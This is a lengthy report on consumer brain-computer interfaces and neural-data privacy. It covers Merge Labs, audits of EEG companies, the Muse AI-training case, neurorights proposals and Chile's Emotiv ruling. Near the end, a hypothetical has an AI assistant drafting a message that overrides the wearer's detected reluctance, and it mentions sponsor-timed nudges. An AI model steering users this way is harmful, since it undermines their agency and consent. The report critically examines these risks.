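Some targets also seem much harder to tolerate than others. In an early trial for obsessive-compulsive disorder that Prasad and colleagues include, only two of the first six patients completed treatment aimed at the caudate nucleus. After the researchers switched to the nearby ventral striatum, ten of the next fifteen did.

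A device that responds automatically to brain activity gives attackers another way to trigger stimulation. Gestala, the Chinese company that Knutsson wrote about, plans a helmet for home use under a doctor's guidance. According to *This Chinese Startup Wants to Build a New Brain-Computer Interface*, the company ultimately wants to detect brain states linked to pain or depression and stimulate the abnormal area in response. An attacker who could forge those readings, as researchers have already done with EEG, might set off stimulation without accessing the device's controls.

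### Access by the maker

Authorised remote access to a brain stimulator is already a commercial service. Since 2021, American doctors have been able to adjust some patients' deep brain stimulators over the internet through Abbott's NeuroSphere Virtual Clinic. Patients avoid a long journey, and a doctor is responsible for each change.

A consumer device might have no doctor involved. Its maker could change the strength, timing or target of stimulation in a routine software update, perhaps for millions of people at once. Digital signatures would not prevent this, because the maker itself would sign the update. An unwelcome update might violate the user's right to mental integrity without anyone noticing, because the effects in the studies above were mostly small and gradual, and a user could easily mistake them for an ordinary change of mood.

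### What a read-only device would prevent

Altman's remark that he might want a "read-only" device therefore matters for safety. eWeek's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Bets on Mind-Reading Tech* quotes him as adding, "That seems like a reasonable thing." But Merge Labs has not made this its policy. Its website describes technologies that "transmit and receive information", according to *OpenAI Invests in Sam Altman’s New Brain-Tech Startup Merge Labs*. Norman also told Core Memory that the brain handles both the input and output of human experience and that an interface must work with "the entirety" of it. The company has a medical reason to want a device that can stimulate the brain as well as read it, since a read-only device could not treat depression by stimulation.

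A truly read-only device would stop hackers and the maker from stimulating the user's brain, but it would not prevent theft of recordings, profiling, forged commands or persuasion through an ordinary screen.

An EEG headset is easy to make read-only because it can be built with no means of stimulation. An ultrasound device, however, has to send sound into the brain to get an echo back, so even a read-only one would contain many of the parts needed to stimulate the brain. Its software might be all that kept it from doing so.

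Ultrasound imaging and stimulation need different pulses. *Repeated Application of Transcranial Diagnostic Ultrasound Towards the Visual Cortex* describes typical imaging pulses as above 2 MHz and no more than three cycles long, whereas stimulation pulses have lower frequencies and often last hundreds of cycles. Three cycles at 2 MHz take 1.5 microseconds, while the anxiety study in the table used 5-millisecond pulses, more than 3,000 times as long.

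Limiting pulse length is therefore a promising safeguard. A circuit that cut off every pulse after a few microseconds would rule out the pulses used in most of these trials, and no software update could remove it. Transducers that work poorly below 1 MHz would add some protection. However, a headset that had to image through the skull might need lower frequencies, which pass through bone more easily, and longer pulses, which can strengthen a weak echo.

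A limit on power alone would not be enough, because human stimulation studies have stayed within the safety limits for ultrasound imaging, as Blackmore, Shrivastava and colleagues (2019) found in *Ultrasound Neuromodulation*. In the anxiety study, for example, the pulses had an intensity of 14.4 watts per square centimetre but were on only 5% of the time, so the average was 0.72 watts per square centimetre, which is the US Food and Drug Administration's limit.

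Even ordinary imaging pulses may affect the brain. *Repeated Application of Transcranial Diagnostic Ultrasound Towards the Visual Cortex* reports that such pulses caused healthy people to see things that were not there. In a 2013 pilot study, patients with chronic pain felt better after exposure to a diagnostic scanner, although Du and colleagues point out that the beam was unfocused and that the patients' mood may have improved because they were in less pain. These effects are much less precise than deliberate stimulation, but they make it hard to promise that an ultrasound device built to read brain activity will never alter it.

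Molecular reporters could make that promise harder to keep. In 2021, Hou and colleagues reported that gas vesicles, the leading candidates for Merge Labs' reporters, made neurons in mice respond to ultrasound. They put the vesicles into the brain directly rather than having the neurons produce them, so the result may not apply to the company's design. Merge Labs would still need to test whether a protein intended only for reading also makes the brain easier to stimulate.

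An independent laboratory could test the hardware by putting the device in a tank of water, measuring its pulses with an underwater microphone, and then trying to make it exceed its limits with altered software. Such tests would make a "read-only" label much easier to verify than a promise about what happens to recordings on a company's servers.

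## How companies already handle brain data

Dozens of companies already sell devices that measure brain activity, mostly for sleep, meditation or concentration. Their conduct suggests what happens to neural data when few rules apply. To learn how a company treats brain recordings, outsiders depend on its privacy policy and on what it admits to journalists.

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, found that nearly 65% of consumer neurotechnology companies use EEG, partly because their products are exempt from medical device regulations. The devices are becoming less conspicuous. *All the World's Neural Data, No Common Rule* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, reports that NextSense launched the first wireless earbuds with EEG sensors in February 2026.

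### The 2024 audit of 30 companies

*Safeguarding Brain Data* (Genser, Damianos and Yuste, 2024), an audit for the Neurorights Foundation, provides the best-known evidence. Yuste chairs the foundation, which campaigns for legal protection of brain data, so the audit does not come from a neutral source. However, its method is clear enough for readers to judge the results themselves.

The team searched online for products that record neural data and can be bought or pre-ordered without going through a health professional. They left out devices that stimulate the brain without measuring it and products sold only to businesses. This left 30 companies, including Emotiv, Muse and OpenBCI. The team collected each company's privacy policy, terms of service and similar agreements. From August 2023, they wrote to the companies up to three times to ask for any documents they had missed, and only 11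 replied.

Two researchers then coded each document separately. For questions such as whether customers can delete their data, they recorded "yes", "no" or "unclear" and the wording that supported the answer. A third researcher helped settle disagreements.

The main finding, which the Norwegian medical journal's editorial cited, was that 29 of the 30 companies appeared to have access to their customers' neural data with no meaningful limits. Only 13 companies' policies mentioned neural data. Another nine mentioned the device but not the neural data, and the other eight covered only the companies' websites.

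| Question | Yes | No | Unclear or not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the company share personal data with third parties? | 20 | 1 | 9 |
| Does it sell data? | 2 (implied) | 4 | 24 |
| Can data pass to a new owner if the company merges or is sold? | 12 | 0 | 18 |
| Can customers withdraw their consent? | 16 | 0 | 14 |
| Can customers delete their data? | 14 | 0 | 16 |

Genser and colleagues conclude that 29 of the 30 companies "can and may" transfer data to third parties, and that more than 85% could sell it in some circumstances. These totals, the most alarming in the audit, depend on the last column because they count a policy's silence as permission. A cautious customer might sensibly do the same, but the totals are not evidence that 29 companies pass on brain recordings. On a stricter reading, 20 companies had policies that allowed them to share some personal data, most often with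 service providers, and two seemed to sell some. Many policies did not make clear whether "personal data" included neural data.

The right to delete data was weaker than it appears in the table. Some companies offered it only to people in places where the law requires it, such as the European Union or California. Almost all of the 14 companies could keep some data after a customer asked them to delete it, often in de-identified form.

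Security promises were rarer still. Six companies mentioned encryption, and five said they would tell customers about a breach.

Some people fear that governments might demand brain data. In the audit, seventeen companies stated that they could hand over data in response to legal requests, and none said it would resist. By contrast, the genetic testing company 23andMe told its customers that it used "all practical legal and administrative resources" to resist requests from law enforcement.

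### What policies cannot show

A privacy policy sets out what a company reserves the right to do. The company may never use some of those rights, or it may do things that the policy leaves out. Genser and colleagues accept this limit and make no claims about the companies' intentions. Readers also can't tell from a policy whether the encryption works or whether "deleted" recordings survive in a backup.

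Ienca and his colleagues examined the technology in 2018 and found that most consumer BCIs did not share data over secure channels. He told Scientific American in 2025, "I believe that has not changed." He was giving an opinion, not reporting a new test, but the sleep mask that exposed its customers' EEG recordings a few months later lends his view some support.

Sometimes the person wearing the device is not the customer. Genser and colleagues describe how an investor in BrainCo, which makes headbands that track concentration, gave 50 of them to a primary school in China. The school reportedly used them to monitor its pupils. The data went to the teacher and to BrainCo's server, but not to the parents. BrainCo said the product was for training concentration, not monitoring it, and the school suspended the programme after a Wall Street Journal video drew wide attention. A better-worded buyer's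 agreement would have done little to protect the pupils, because they were not the buyers.

A later and larger review suggests that the industry's policies have not improved much. In November 2026, the magazine Science published a year-long investigation of 57 companies that collect brain data. Bradbury (2026), in *Muse sleep band users weren’t told their brain data was training AI*, summarises the results for the security firm Malwarebytes. Only six of the companies (11%) explicitly said they would not sell users' brain data, compared with 13% in the 2024 audit. Fifteen (26%) had either no privacy policy or one that covered only website visitors, almost the same share as in that audit.

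More than two-thirds of the companies allowed brain data to pass to a new owner, up from 40% in the earlier review. The two reviews covered different sets of companies and may have counted differently, so the rise does not prove that individual companies changed their policies. Still, a customer who trusts one company today may later find that a different one holds their recordings.

### The Muse recordings

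The most detailed case in the Science investigation, conducted with the Pulitzer Center's AI Accountability Network, concerns Interaxon, the Canadian maker of the Muse headband. According to Tom's Hardware's *Wearable sleep trackers are using your brainwaves to train AI models*, Interaxon's devices record EEG and other physiological measurements while people sleep, and the company turns these into reports for users.

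Interaxon used about 50,000 hours of customers' EEG recordings to train a "brain foundation model". The "tens of millions of hours" cited in some coverage is the total that consumer companies have accumulated between them, not the amount Interaxon used for training. According to Tom's Hardware, several companies were developing such models from customers' recordings and had not initially explicitly disclosed this in their privacy policies.

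Interaxon had not explicitly told its customers that their recordings would train AI. When Genser and colleagues audited the Muse policy, it described a voluntary research programme whose members agreed to share de-identified data, including EEG, with third parties for purposes including studying the brain and improving products. A customer could have agreed to this without guessing that recordings of their sleep might help build a general-purpose AI model.

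Interaxon trained machine-learning models on its users' recordings after removing names and email addresses. When Science asked about the practice, the company's chief marketing officer, Nadia Kumentas, acknowledged that it should explicitly inform users. Interaxon then changed its privacy policy to disclose that it uses de-identified data to train machine-learning models.

The new policy helps people who read it before they buy a headband. It does much less for earlier customers, whose recordings had already shaped the model. As Bradbury points out, removing their influence is extremely difficult. The surest method would be to retrain the model without their data, but the expense gives a company good reason to refuse. Customers may not notice when a policy changes, and only ten of the 30 companies in the 2024 audit committed to meaningfully notifying them.

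There is a reasonable case for training such models. Bradbury gives the example of a model that learns to recognise seizure-related patterns, and calls such research laudable as long as the company first tells the people whose data it uses. Tech Times UK's *Muse Users' Brain Data Was Used To Train AI* (2026) notes that the investigation did not establish that Interaxon's model can detect seizures. If a model could, its benefit would be hard to separate from its privacy risk, because someone who bought a headband to sleep better might have given its maker evidence of epilepsy.

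### Why removing names is not enough

People's skulls and brain folds differ, so the same mental state produces a slightly different EEG in each person. Some of those differences are stable over time. Removing the name from a brain recording is therefore a little like removing it from a voice recording, because anyone with another sample may be able to match the two.

In 2018, researchers at Korea University tested whether EEG recordings of 17 people at rest could be used to identify them. According to Tech Times UK, their method had an average accuracy of 88.4%, compared with about 6% for random guessing.

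That result is impressive, but the system already had labelled recordings of all 17 people and only had to choose among them. If a system wrongly matches two strangers once in every 1,000 comparisons, the chance of a false match among 16 wrong candidates is under 2%. Among a million users, the same error rate would produce about 1,000 false matches, making the right person hard to pick out.

Other information can narrow the group of candidates again. If someone knows roughly where a user lives, how old they are and when they go to bed, a million candidates might shrink to a few dozen. Consumer devices often come with an app that gathers such details. The Scientific American opinion article *Wearable Brain Devices Will Challenge Our Mental Privacy* reports that the Chinese company Entertech has collected millions of raw EEG recordings along with personal information, and that its privacy policy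 also covers GPS signals and the websites a person may be visiting.

In 2024, Genser and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone could yet identify individual users from consumer devices' neural data, because the databases were small. They expected this to change as the databases grew. A larger database is more likely to contain a named recording of the person someone is looking for, but it could also make identification harder because it contains more people with similar recordings. Muse headbands have fewer electrodes than clinical EEG systems, so results from clinical recordings may not apply to them.

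The uncertainty matters because many companies' promises depend on the word "identifiable". Emotiv's *Privacy Policy* gives EEG data as an example of "non-identifiable information". The company stores the recordings under a separate ID number and links them to a customer's name only through the customer's account. This helps protect customers if someone steals only the recordings, but Emotiv can still tell whose they are because it keeps the link.

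Other companies use similar wording. NextSense's *How we keep your data safe* states that the company does not sell personal data, but its limits on sharing apply to "identifiable" data. Neurable, which sells headphones with EEG sensors, collects raw EEG only from people who opt in. This is a better default than most, but Neurable may share de-identified data with third parties for its "lawful business purposes". At the time of the audit, OpenBCI told customers it could disclose "without restriction" information that did not identify them.

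Ienca and Farahany told Scientific American that they also worry about inferences, such as an estimate of someone's mental health or political allegiance. A promise not to sell "brain data" might not cover those.

Ultrasound could make brain data harder to anonymize. Blood vessels, which Griggs and colleagues used as landmarks in monkeys, might also reveal that two recordings came from the same person, as retinal scans can. There appears to be no published test of this in people. A company could reduce the risk by keeping only the measurements its decoder needs and deleting the images, but it would lose data that might be useful for training later models.

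### The founders' record with iris scans

World, the identity project that connects Altman, Blania and Herbig, uses a device called the Orb to scan people's irises and confirm that each account belongs to a different human. In many countries, it has offered cryptocurrency to people who sign up.

Regulators in several countries have objected. In March 2024, Spain's data protection agency ordered the project to stop collecting data there for up to three months, after complaints that it gave people too little information, scanned minors and did not let people withdraw their consent. Two months later, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered it to stop scanning irises and faces. The commissioner found the collection excessive and objected to its plan to keep data for up to ten years to train AI models. In December 2024, the Bavarian regulator that supervises the project in the European Union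 ordered it to set up a deletion procedure that complied with EU law and to erase some data it had collected without a sufficient legal basis. In May 2025, Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete Kenyans' biometric data, partly because the offer of cryptocurrency had undermined their consent.

The company accused the Spanish agency of making misleading claims about its technology. It also appealed against the Bavarian decision, which it said mainly concerned methods it had already replaced. World says it converts each iris image into a numerical code and deletes the image by default. Since 2024 it has also split the codes into fragments held by separate organisations, so that none of them can read a complete code alone. It argues that this makes the data anonymous.

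That argument resembles the one about EEG. In both, a company removes the obvious identifiers and says the remaining data can no longer be linked to a person, while critics reply that the data is inherently distinctive. The Hong Kong finding is also similar to the Muse case, since both involve keeping data from people's bodies to train AI.

The comparison with World has limits, because Merge Labs is a separate company and three of its founders come from academic research, where ethics boards review how scientists handle participants' data. Its first users should be patients in medical trials, whereas World scanned members of the public who wanted cryptocurrency. Splitting the codes also counts in the founders' favour, since it is a stronger protection than any that the consumer EEG companies described above seem to offer. But World introduced it after scanning millions of people. If Merge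 Labs followed the same order, the early recordings would have the weakest protection.

The data also differs. One iris scan is enough to identify someone, and it reveals little else. A BCI would record for hours at a time, and its recordings could reveal more as decoders improve. In that respect, a mistake with brain data could be worse than any that regulators found at World.

### What trial volunteers want

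The BCI Pioneers Coalition, a group of people who have lived with brain implants, published *OUR BCI* on 10 November 2026. The paper makes recommendations for trials of implanted BCIs in 13 areas, from recruitment to care after a trial ends. Ian Burkhart, who had an implant for seven and a half years, developed the project with Canadian academics Amanda van Beinum and Jennifer Chandler. Coalition members worked out the recommendations in online discussions over a year.

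The volunteers want researchers to treat brain data as the participant's personal information, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. They also want access to their own data on request, and to be able to share it with their doctors despite any embargo or non-disclosure agreement.

These requests are modest, but the first conflicts directly with Emotiv's description of EEG as non-identifiable. Galen Buckwalter, who helped lead the project, put the point more strongly in an earlier interview with The Record, saying that researchers "have a piece of me there, of my individual person".

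Most of Merge Labs' critics worried about too many people seeing a user's brain data and overlooked whether users could see it themselves. Some volunteers have had to worry about getting access to their own recordings, and a rule that simply locked the recordings away could make access harder.

The BCI Pioneers Coalition speaks for a small group. Roughly 90 people had received implants to control assistive technology over two decades, according to Scientific American, and only some of them took part. Their recommendations are voluntary for now, although the coalition wants the field to work towards a binding code. The recommendations would still suit Merge Labs well if its first device sits inside the skull, because its first participants would be in much the same position as these implant recipients. But a healthy person who later bought a headset would have no research team to negotiate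 with.

### Would Merge Labs share data with OpenAI?

As of early December 2026, neither Merge Labs nor OpenAI appears to have published an agreement to share users' neural data, or a promise not to. Anything beyond OpenAI's stake and its promised help with foundation models is inference, and how likely the companies are to share data depends on the type of data.

OpenAI would almost certainly receive some decoded messages, because ChatGPT can't answer a question a user thinks unless the question reaches it, just as a typed one does. One Neuralink trial volunteer already uses Grok, the chatbot from Musk's own AI company, to help draft replies. This arrangement does not require the chatbot's maker to receive any brain recordings.

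Training a foundation model requires recordings from many people. Merge Labs could send copies to OpenAI, but Merge Labs and its users would have to trust OpenAI to protect and eventually delete them. Merge Labs could instead let OpenAI's engineers work on Merge Labs' servers, or train the model itself with OpenAI's software. Either approach would keep the recordings at Merge Labs, but OpenAI might still receive the finished model and any traces of users' data in it. Scientific American reports that Synchron has a similar partnership with the chip company Nvidia to build foundation models.

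Everyday use could create a third flow of data. If the AI that adapts to each user ran on OpenAI's servers, the company would receive a continuous stream of that user's brain signals, whether or not it used them for training. The signals could stay on the device if the AI ran there instead.

If OpenAI bought Merge Labs, it would probably also acquire the brain recordings, unless Merge Labs had promised otherwise. Most companies in the Science review had reserved the right to transfer data this way.

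A commitment from Merge Labs on data use would be most useful before its first recording, since Interaxon's customers learned about the training too late to keep their data out of the model. The first details may come from the consent form for Merge Labs' first human trial, which should tell participants who will receive their data and for what purpose.

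## What neurorights proposals would ask of a consumer device

Merge Labs could answer most of the open questions about its users' data with a clear promise, but campaigners for neurorights do not want to let companies choose whether to make one. Neurorights are proposed human rights that would protect the brain and mind from misuse of neurotechnology. Campaigners wrote their proposals mainly for governments, in broad terms, so the requirements for a product are not immediately clear. The obvious test case is the device Altman described, a headset that decodes what its wearer intends and sends the result to an AI assistant.

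### The main proposals

Cognitive liberty is the oldest of these ideas. *On Neurorights* traces its history and quotes an early definition from the 2000s: "the right and freedom to control one's own consciousness and electrochemical thought process". One of its leading advocates is Farahany, who warned about Merge Labs before its launch. According to *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, an essay on AI and neural interfaces, she argues that people who know their thinking is observable will start to censor their thoughts as well as their words. She also wants to distinguish what a person deliberately expresses from what passes through their mind.

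Ienca and Andorno's *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* (2017) uses cognitive liberty more narrowly, as a right to refuse coercive uses of neurotechnology. It adds three other rights. Mental privacy protects people against illegitimate access to their brain information, including signals they do not consciously control. Mental integrity is violated only if someone manipulates a person's neural signals without consent and causes physical or psychological harm. Psychological continuity protects a person's identity and habitual preferences from changes that others make without consent, even harmless ones.

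Yuste, Genser and Herrmann, in *It’s Time for Neuro-Rights*, list five rights, which overlap with these only in part.

| What the right protects | Ienca and Andorno | Yuste and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the mind | Mental privacy | Mental privacy |
| The brain, from harmful interference | Mental integrity | Identity |
| A person's sense of self | Psychological continuity | Identity |
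| Freedom to choose | Cognitive liberty | Agency |
| A fair share of the benefits | None | Fair access to mental augmentation |
| Equal treatment by software | None | Protection from algorithmic bias |

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which its 194 member states adopted in November 2025, contains much more specific advice, some of it about consumer products. It is not legally binding, but Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* points out that it could shape later laws, since UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI partly inspired the European Union's AI Act.

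The legal scholar Jan Christoph Bublitz (2022), in *Novel Neurorights*, argues that campaigners should stop lobbying for the five rights. If every important interest becomes a human right, he writes, human rights lose their special force. He concludes that none of the five meets the criteria that the lawyer Philip Alston proposed in 1984, which require, for example, that a new right be precise enough to create identifiable duties and not merely repeat existing law.

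*A Latin American perspective on neurodiplomacy* reports that Ienca and Andorno maintain that their own four rights meet Alston's criteria. Their definitions are more precise. A court could check the three conditions for mental integrity one at a time, but it would struggle to decide whether a headset had respected someone's free will.

### Mental privacy

Yuste's campaign stated on its website, which Bublitz quotes, that any data from measuring neural activity "should be kept private" and called for strict regulation of its sale and commercial transfer. A more workable reading of this is that the device should send only what the wearer has chosen to send, since a literal reading would stop the headset from sending anything to an assistant.

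*Superintelligence, Superintimate* proposes that a medical BCI, or a hub close to it, decode the raw signals and transmit only the resulting command. If the same rule applied to the headset, OpenAI and Merge Labs could not train a foundation model on its brain images unless users separately agreed to share them.

*Promises but Also Perils* (Lavazza, 2026) explains why a single agreement would not be enough. Someone may be happy for a BCI to decode their inner speech while it is switched on, yet object to continuous recording, long-term storage or the use of their data to train other systems. Agreeing to the decoding is not "a general waiver of mental privacy". On this view, a headset maker would need separate permission for each use, and Interaxon would clearly have broken this rule by training on its customers' sleep recordings.

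The essay also suggests that commercial BCIs should decode only from the brain areas that produce movement, unless users give informed consent to more. It states that private thoughts lie elsewhere and "remain untouched". This is too optimistic, because Kunz and colleagues decoded inner speech from the motor cortex. The limit would conflict with Merge Labs' plans, since Norman wants to image much or all of the brain.

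None of this would necessarily keep recordings from the police. Ienca and Andorno do not treat mental privacy as absolute. They see good initial reasons to allow compulsory brain scans, with a court warrant, when investigators reasonably suspect someone of a serious crime, but they add that the question is harder if a scan counts as testimony, because people have a right not to incriminate themselves. A company that wanted to protect users from such demands would do better to delete the recordings than to rely on a right to mental privacy.

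Bublitz doubts that mental privacy needs to be a separate right. International law already protects privacy in general, and he sees no reason why the privacy of the mind should differ in principle from the privacy of the bedroom. He points out that a famous 1890 article on privacy covered a person's "thoughts, sentiments, and emotions".

Yuste and colleagues reply that the existing protection is too vague. The main UN treaty on civil and political rights forbids arbitrary interference with privacy, but they note that the official commentary on that provision does not mention the privacy of thoughts. Ienca and Andorno consider existing protection inadequate because privacy law usually protects information that a person has recorded or shared, while a BCI collects information directly from the brain, often before the person could decide whether to share it.

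These replies show that the law needs to be clearer, but not that it needs a new right. A new official commentary could also clarify the law, and Yuste and colleagues include one among their proposals. The result for the headset would be much the same either way.

A harder objection is that rules shouldn't single out neural data. Bublitz asks what makes brain data so different from a person's Google searches, bank records or movements. A rule about brain data also might not cover Aleph's silent speech system, which images the tongue.

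UNESCO's Recommendation avoids this problem because it also covers data such as eye movements and heart rate when they can be used to infer mental states, according to a summary by three of UNESCO's national commissions. *Neuroscience informed risk assessment and management in forensic mental healthcare* similarly distinguishes neural data, which reflects the brain's structure and function, from mental data, which results from interpreting neural data. If a device inferred from an ultrasound image that its wearer was anxious, the image would be neural data and the inference would be mental data.

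A rule covering conclusions about a person's mental state would protect the wearer whether anxiety showed up in their blood flow, pulse or typing. The drawback is that it could also cover ordinary chatbots, which can guess a user's mood from their messages.

### Mental integrity and identity

If the headset could stimulate the brain, mental integrity would require the wearer's informed consent to the stimulation. The maker could not use a routine update to target a new brain area or raise the intensity. It would also have to secure the controls against attackers.

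Forged commands fit the definition less well. Ienca and Andorno treat hijacking a brain-controlled wheelchair as a threat to the user's integrity, but forging a signal after it has left the head does not alter the user's neurons.

The requirement of harm leaves another gap. If a company secretly used ultrasound to make customers more willing to buy, an effect similar to the one in the virtual maze experiment, it might be impossible to show that anyone had been harmed. The right to psychological continuity would still forbid this. Ienca and Andorno even extend the right to subliminal advertising, which influences people without acting directly on their neurons.

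UNESCO's Recommendation addresses these business practices more directly. According to Inside Privacy, it recommends that countries prohibit the use of neural data in recommender systems for manipulative purposes, restrict its use for "nudging", and ban the use of neurotechnology for marketing during sleep. Under such rules, an assistant could still recommend a restaurant, but it could not time a sponsor's promotion to moments when the wearer's brain activity showed weak resistance.

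The identity right in the five-part list is harder to apply. The campaign's website warned that neurotechnology could blur the line between a person's consciousness and "external technological inputs". Bublitz asks whether smartphones already do this, and whether the right would prevent people from merging with technology if they wanted to. That objection is especially strong here because Merge Labs exists to link brains with AI. The right would rule out the company's product if it forbade all such blurring, but would add little to the right to agency if it forbade only blurring without consent.

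The concern behind the vague wording is real, at least for stimulation. Ienca and Andorno cite a study of people with deep brain stimulators in which more than half described feeling unfamiliar to themselves after surgery. One said, "I feel like a robot." A maker that took this seriously would check users for personality changes over months and make it easy to stop. For a read-only headset, it might be enough to mark clearly which words came from the wearer and which from the AI.

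### Fair access and bias

Yuste and colleagues want the benefits of mental augmentation to be distributed justly. Bublitz asks whether this means giving people access or only making access equal. A company that sold to nobody would meet only the second demand. He also doubts that countries with different views of enhancement could agree on one standard.

Fair access can also conflict with privacy. The easiest way to make a headset cheap is to make money from customers' data, as social media companies do. A fair access rule based only on price would reward this. A better rule would require the cheapest version to have the same privacy protections as the most expensive one.

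UNESCO's Recommendation says that healthy children should not use neurotechnology to improve their performance, so a company following it could not market the headset to parents as a study aid. It also asks countries to ban pressuring anyone to use neurotechnology for enhancement. Under such a ban, an employer could offer the headset to staff but could not make promotion depend on wearing it.

The right to protection from bias would require the maker to test whether the headset works equally well for different people. Some hairstyles could trap more air under the sensors and make readings much less reliable. A language model could also misread people whose dialect was rare in its training data. The maker would have to measure these differences before launch, fix the ones it could and publish the ones that remained.

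Yuste and colleagues also worry about how others use the output. A hiring algorithm, for example, might reject someone because it misinterprets her brain data. Bublitz replies that human prejudice may be worse than algorithmic bias, and that rules on biased software belong in general AI law. His argument is strong for hiring, where the same problem arises without brain data. But a headset that fails for some of its buyers has a product fault, and its maker is in the best position to find it.

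### When the assistant finishes the thought

Agency is the hardest right to apply, because a helpful assistant is supposed to anticipate what people want. Suppose a friend invites the wearer to dinner, and the wearer feels slightly reluctant but hasn't decided. The headset detects some of this, the assistant drafts "I'd love to come!", and the wearer accepts the draft with a mental click. It is unclear whether the decision was the wearer's own.

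Part of this arrangement already exists, since a Neuralink volunteer uses Grok to help draft his replies. *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (2025) expects future systems to act on preparatory brain activity, before the user forms a conscious intention, and warns that the boundary between what the user intends and what the AI does "may become almost invisible". Reluctance about a dinner can last for minutes, so even slow blood-flow signals might reveal it.

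The assistant could draft an acceptance even though her brain activity pointed towards a refusal. A decoder with a language model typically combines two estimates:

P(message | signal) ∝ P(signal | message) × P(message)

The term on the left is the probability of a message given the brain signal. On the right, the first term measures how well the signal fits that message, and the second is the probability the language model gave the message beforehand. Suppose the signal fits a refusal 1.5 times as well as an acceptance, but the model, trained on millions of polite replies, gives acceptance four times the probability of refusal. The combined odds are 4 ÷ 1.5, or about 2.7 to 1 in favour of accepting. These numbers are invented, but any decoder with a strong language model and a weak brain signal can behave this way.

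Maslen and Rainey (2020), in *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech*, point out that the user cannot control this contribution, which matters particularly when the output is speech. *Recommendations for promoting user agency in the design of speech neuroprostheses* compares today's language models to autocorrect. It shares the concern in principle but argues that people should judge it in light of what speech decoders can currently do. This is a strong reply for someone who is paralysed, because a decoder that keeps choosing the wrong words also takes control away. But autocorrect recovers a message that the user has already formed, whereas the assistant supplied a message that the dinner guest had not formed.

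Her acceptance still matters a good deal. If she read the draft, understood it and could have rejected it just as easily, her friend can fairly expect her at dinner. People often let a spouse or colleague talk them into things, and those are still their own decisions. But a spouse can't see her hesitation in her brain activity and isn't trying to increase a company's sales. She is responsible for the message, but the maker is responsible for what the assistant offered her, when and why.

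The proposals handle the case quite differently:

- **Ienca and Andorno** would find no breach of cognitive liberty, since nobody forced her, or of mental integrity, since nobody manipulated her neural signals. Mental privacy is the more likely problem, because the headset used a hesitation she had not chosen to share. Psychological continuity would matter if many such suggestions gradually changed her preferences without her consent.
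- **Yuste and colleagues** protect the freedom to choose one's own actions. The campaign's website added that people should have "ultimate control" over their decisions, without "unknown manipulation" by neurotechnology. An openly labelled draft would probably pass, while one that a restaurant had secretly paid for would not. Bublitz objects that philosophers have argued for centuries about whether anyone has ultimate control, and would prefer a well-defined right against manipulation.
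- **Farahany's** distinction between deliberate expression and passing mental states suggests that the assistant spoke too soon. Her click was deliberate, but her reluctance was not a request for a draft.
- **UNESCO's** Recommendation would be most concerned with whether the suggestion was a manipulative nudge. Dafna Feinholz of UNESCO told UN News (2025) that neurotechnology needs a "chain of accountability". Her comparison was with a restaurant, where customers can complain about a bad meal without knowing how to cook.

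The simplest design rule that follows from Farahany's distinction is that the assistant should wait until the wearer deliberately asks for help. It could then show an acceptance and a refusal with equal prominence and make it just as easy to choose neither, though this would be slower. *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) cites comparisons of brain-controlled robots in which more automation reduced users' workload, while shared control could better preserve their agency when the decoding was uncertain. The paper recommends that studies report when a system acts by itself, asks for confirmation, does nothing or returns control to the user, and a headset maker could publish the same information.

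*Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* proposes a "guardian model" to ensure that subconscious brain activity supports conscious control instead of bypassing it. This may help, but users would have to trust another AI system and whoever trained it.

### Chile's reform and the Emotiv ruling

In October 2021, Chile became the first country to protect brain activity in its constitution. The original plan was to include all five of Yuste's rights, but legislators had trouble defining terms such as "mind" and "thoughts" and settled on a more general clause. It requires scientific and technological development to respect people's physical and mental integrity, and requires the law to give special protection to brain activity and the information drawn from it.

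Nobody in either chamber voted against the reform. Belisario, Villavicencio Miranda and Zúñiga Fajuri (2026), in *Neuroderechos en Chile*, find this worrying because they think it reflects a lack of serious debate. They also consider the clause redundant, since the constitution already protected privacy and mental integrity.

The clause soon reached the courts. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had helped to propose it, bought an Emotiv Insight headset online and received it in March 2022. He accepted the company's terms and recorded his brain activity with a free licence, which did not let him export his recordings from Emotiv's cloud. Girardi argued that this exposed him to risks including hacking, surveillance and the sale of his data, and that Emotiv kept brain data for research even after customers closed their accounts.

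Emotiv replied that he had expressly consented, had never asked it to delete anything and was complaining about hypothetical risks. It also said that because it had anonymised the research data, the data counted as statistics and fell outside Chile's data protection law.

In August 2023, the Supreme Court of Chile overturned a lower court's decision and found for Girardi. It held that scientific research on people requires specific consent that states the purpose. A customer does not give that consent by accepting a device's terms, and anonymising the data afterwards does not remove the need for it. The court also held that the authorities should have examined a technology this personal before allowing its sale. It found violations of Girardi's rights to physical and mental integrity and to privacy.

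The court ordered Emotiv to delete his data and told the health and customs authorities to assess the headset. It did not grant his requests to make Emotiv rewrite its privacy policy and to suspend sales until it did. Yuste told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that the ruling was "a real foot in the door for future brain jurisprudence."

Chilean judgments bind only the parties to a case, so the Emotiv ruling gave the company's other customers no automatic right to deletion. In 2024, the health authority concluded that Insight was not a medical device, because Emotiv did not sell it for diagnosis or treatment, and so fell outside the authority's ordinary powers. Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* adds that the court did not clearly explain how the law should treat scores or profiles that software derives from a recording.

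Belisario and colleagues also criticise the court for relying on a law about scientific research when the dispute was about personal data, and for never deciding whether brain recordings are personal data. In their view, Girardi could have won deletion under the ordinary data protection rules. They describe the lawsuit as staged to promote neurorights, and Girardi as a sophisticated buyer who had knowingly accepted the risk.

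These criticisms weaken the ruling as support for a new kind of right. Its reasoning on consent is still useful because the court rejected the argument that companies can use brain data freely after removing names. If another court followed that reasoning, Merge Labs could not rely on a headset's general terms to cover research by OpenAI. The ruling does not settle whether training a commercial AI model counts as scientific research.

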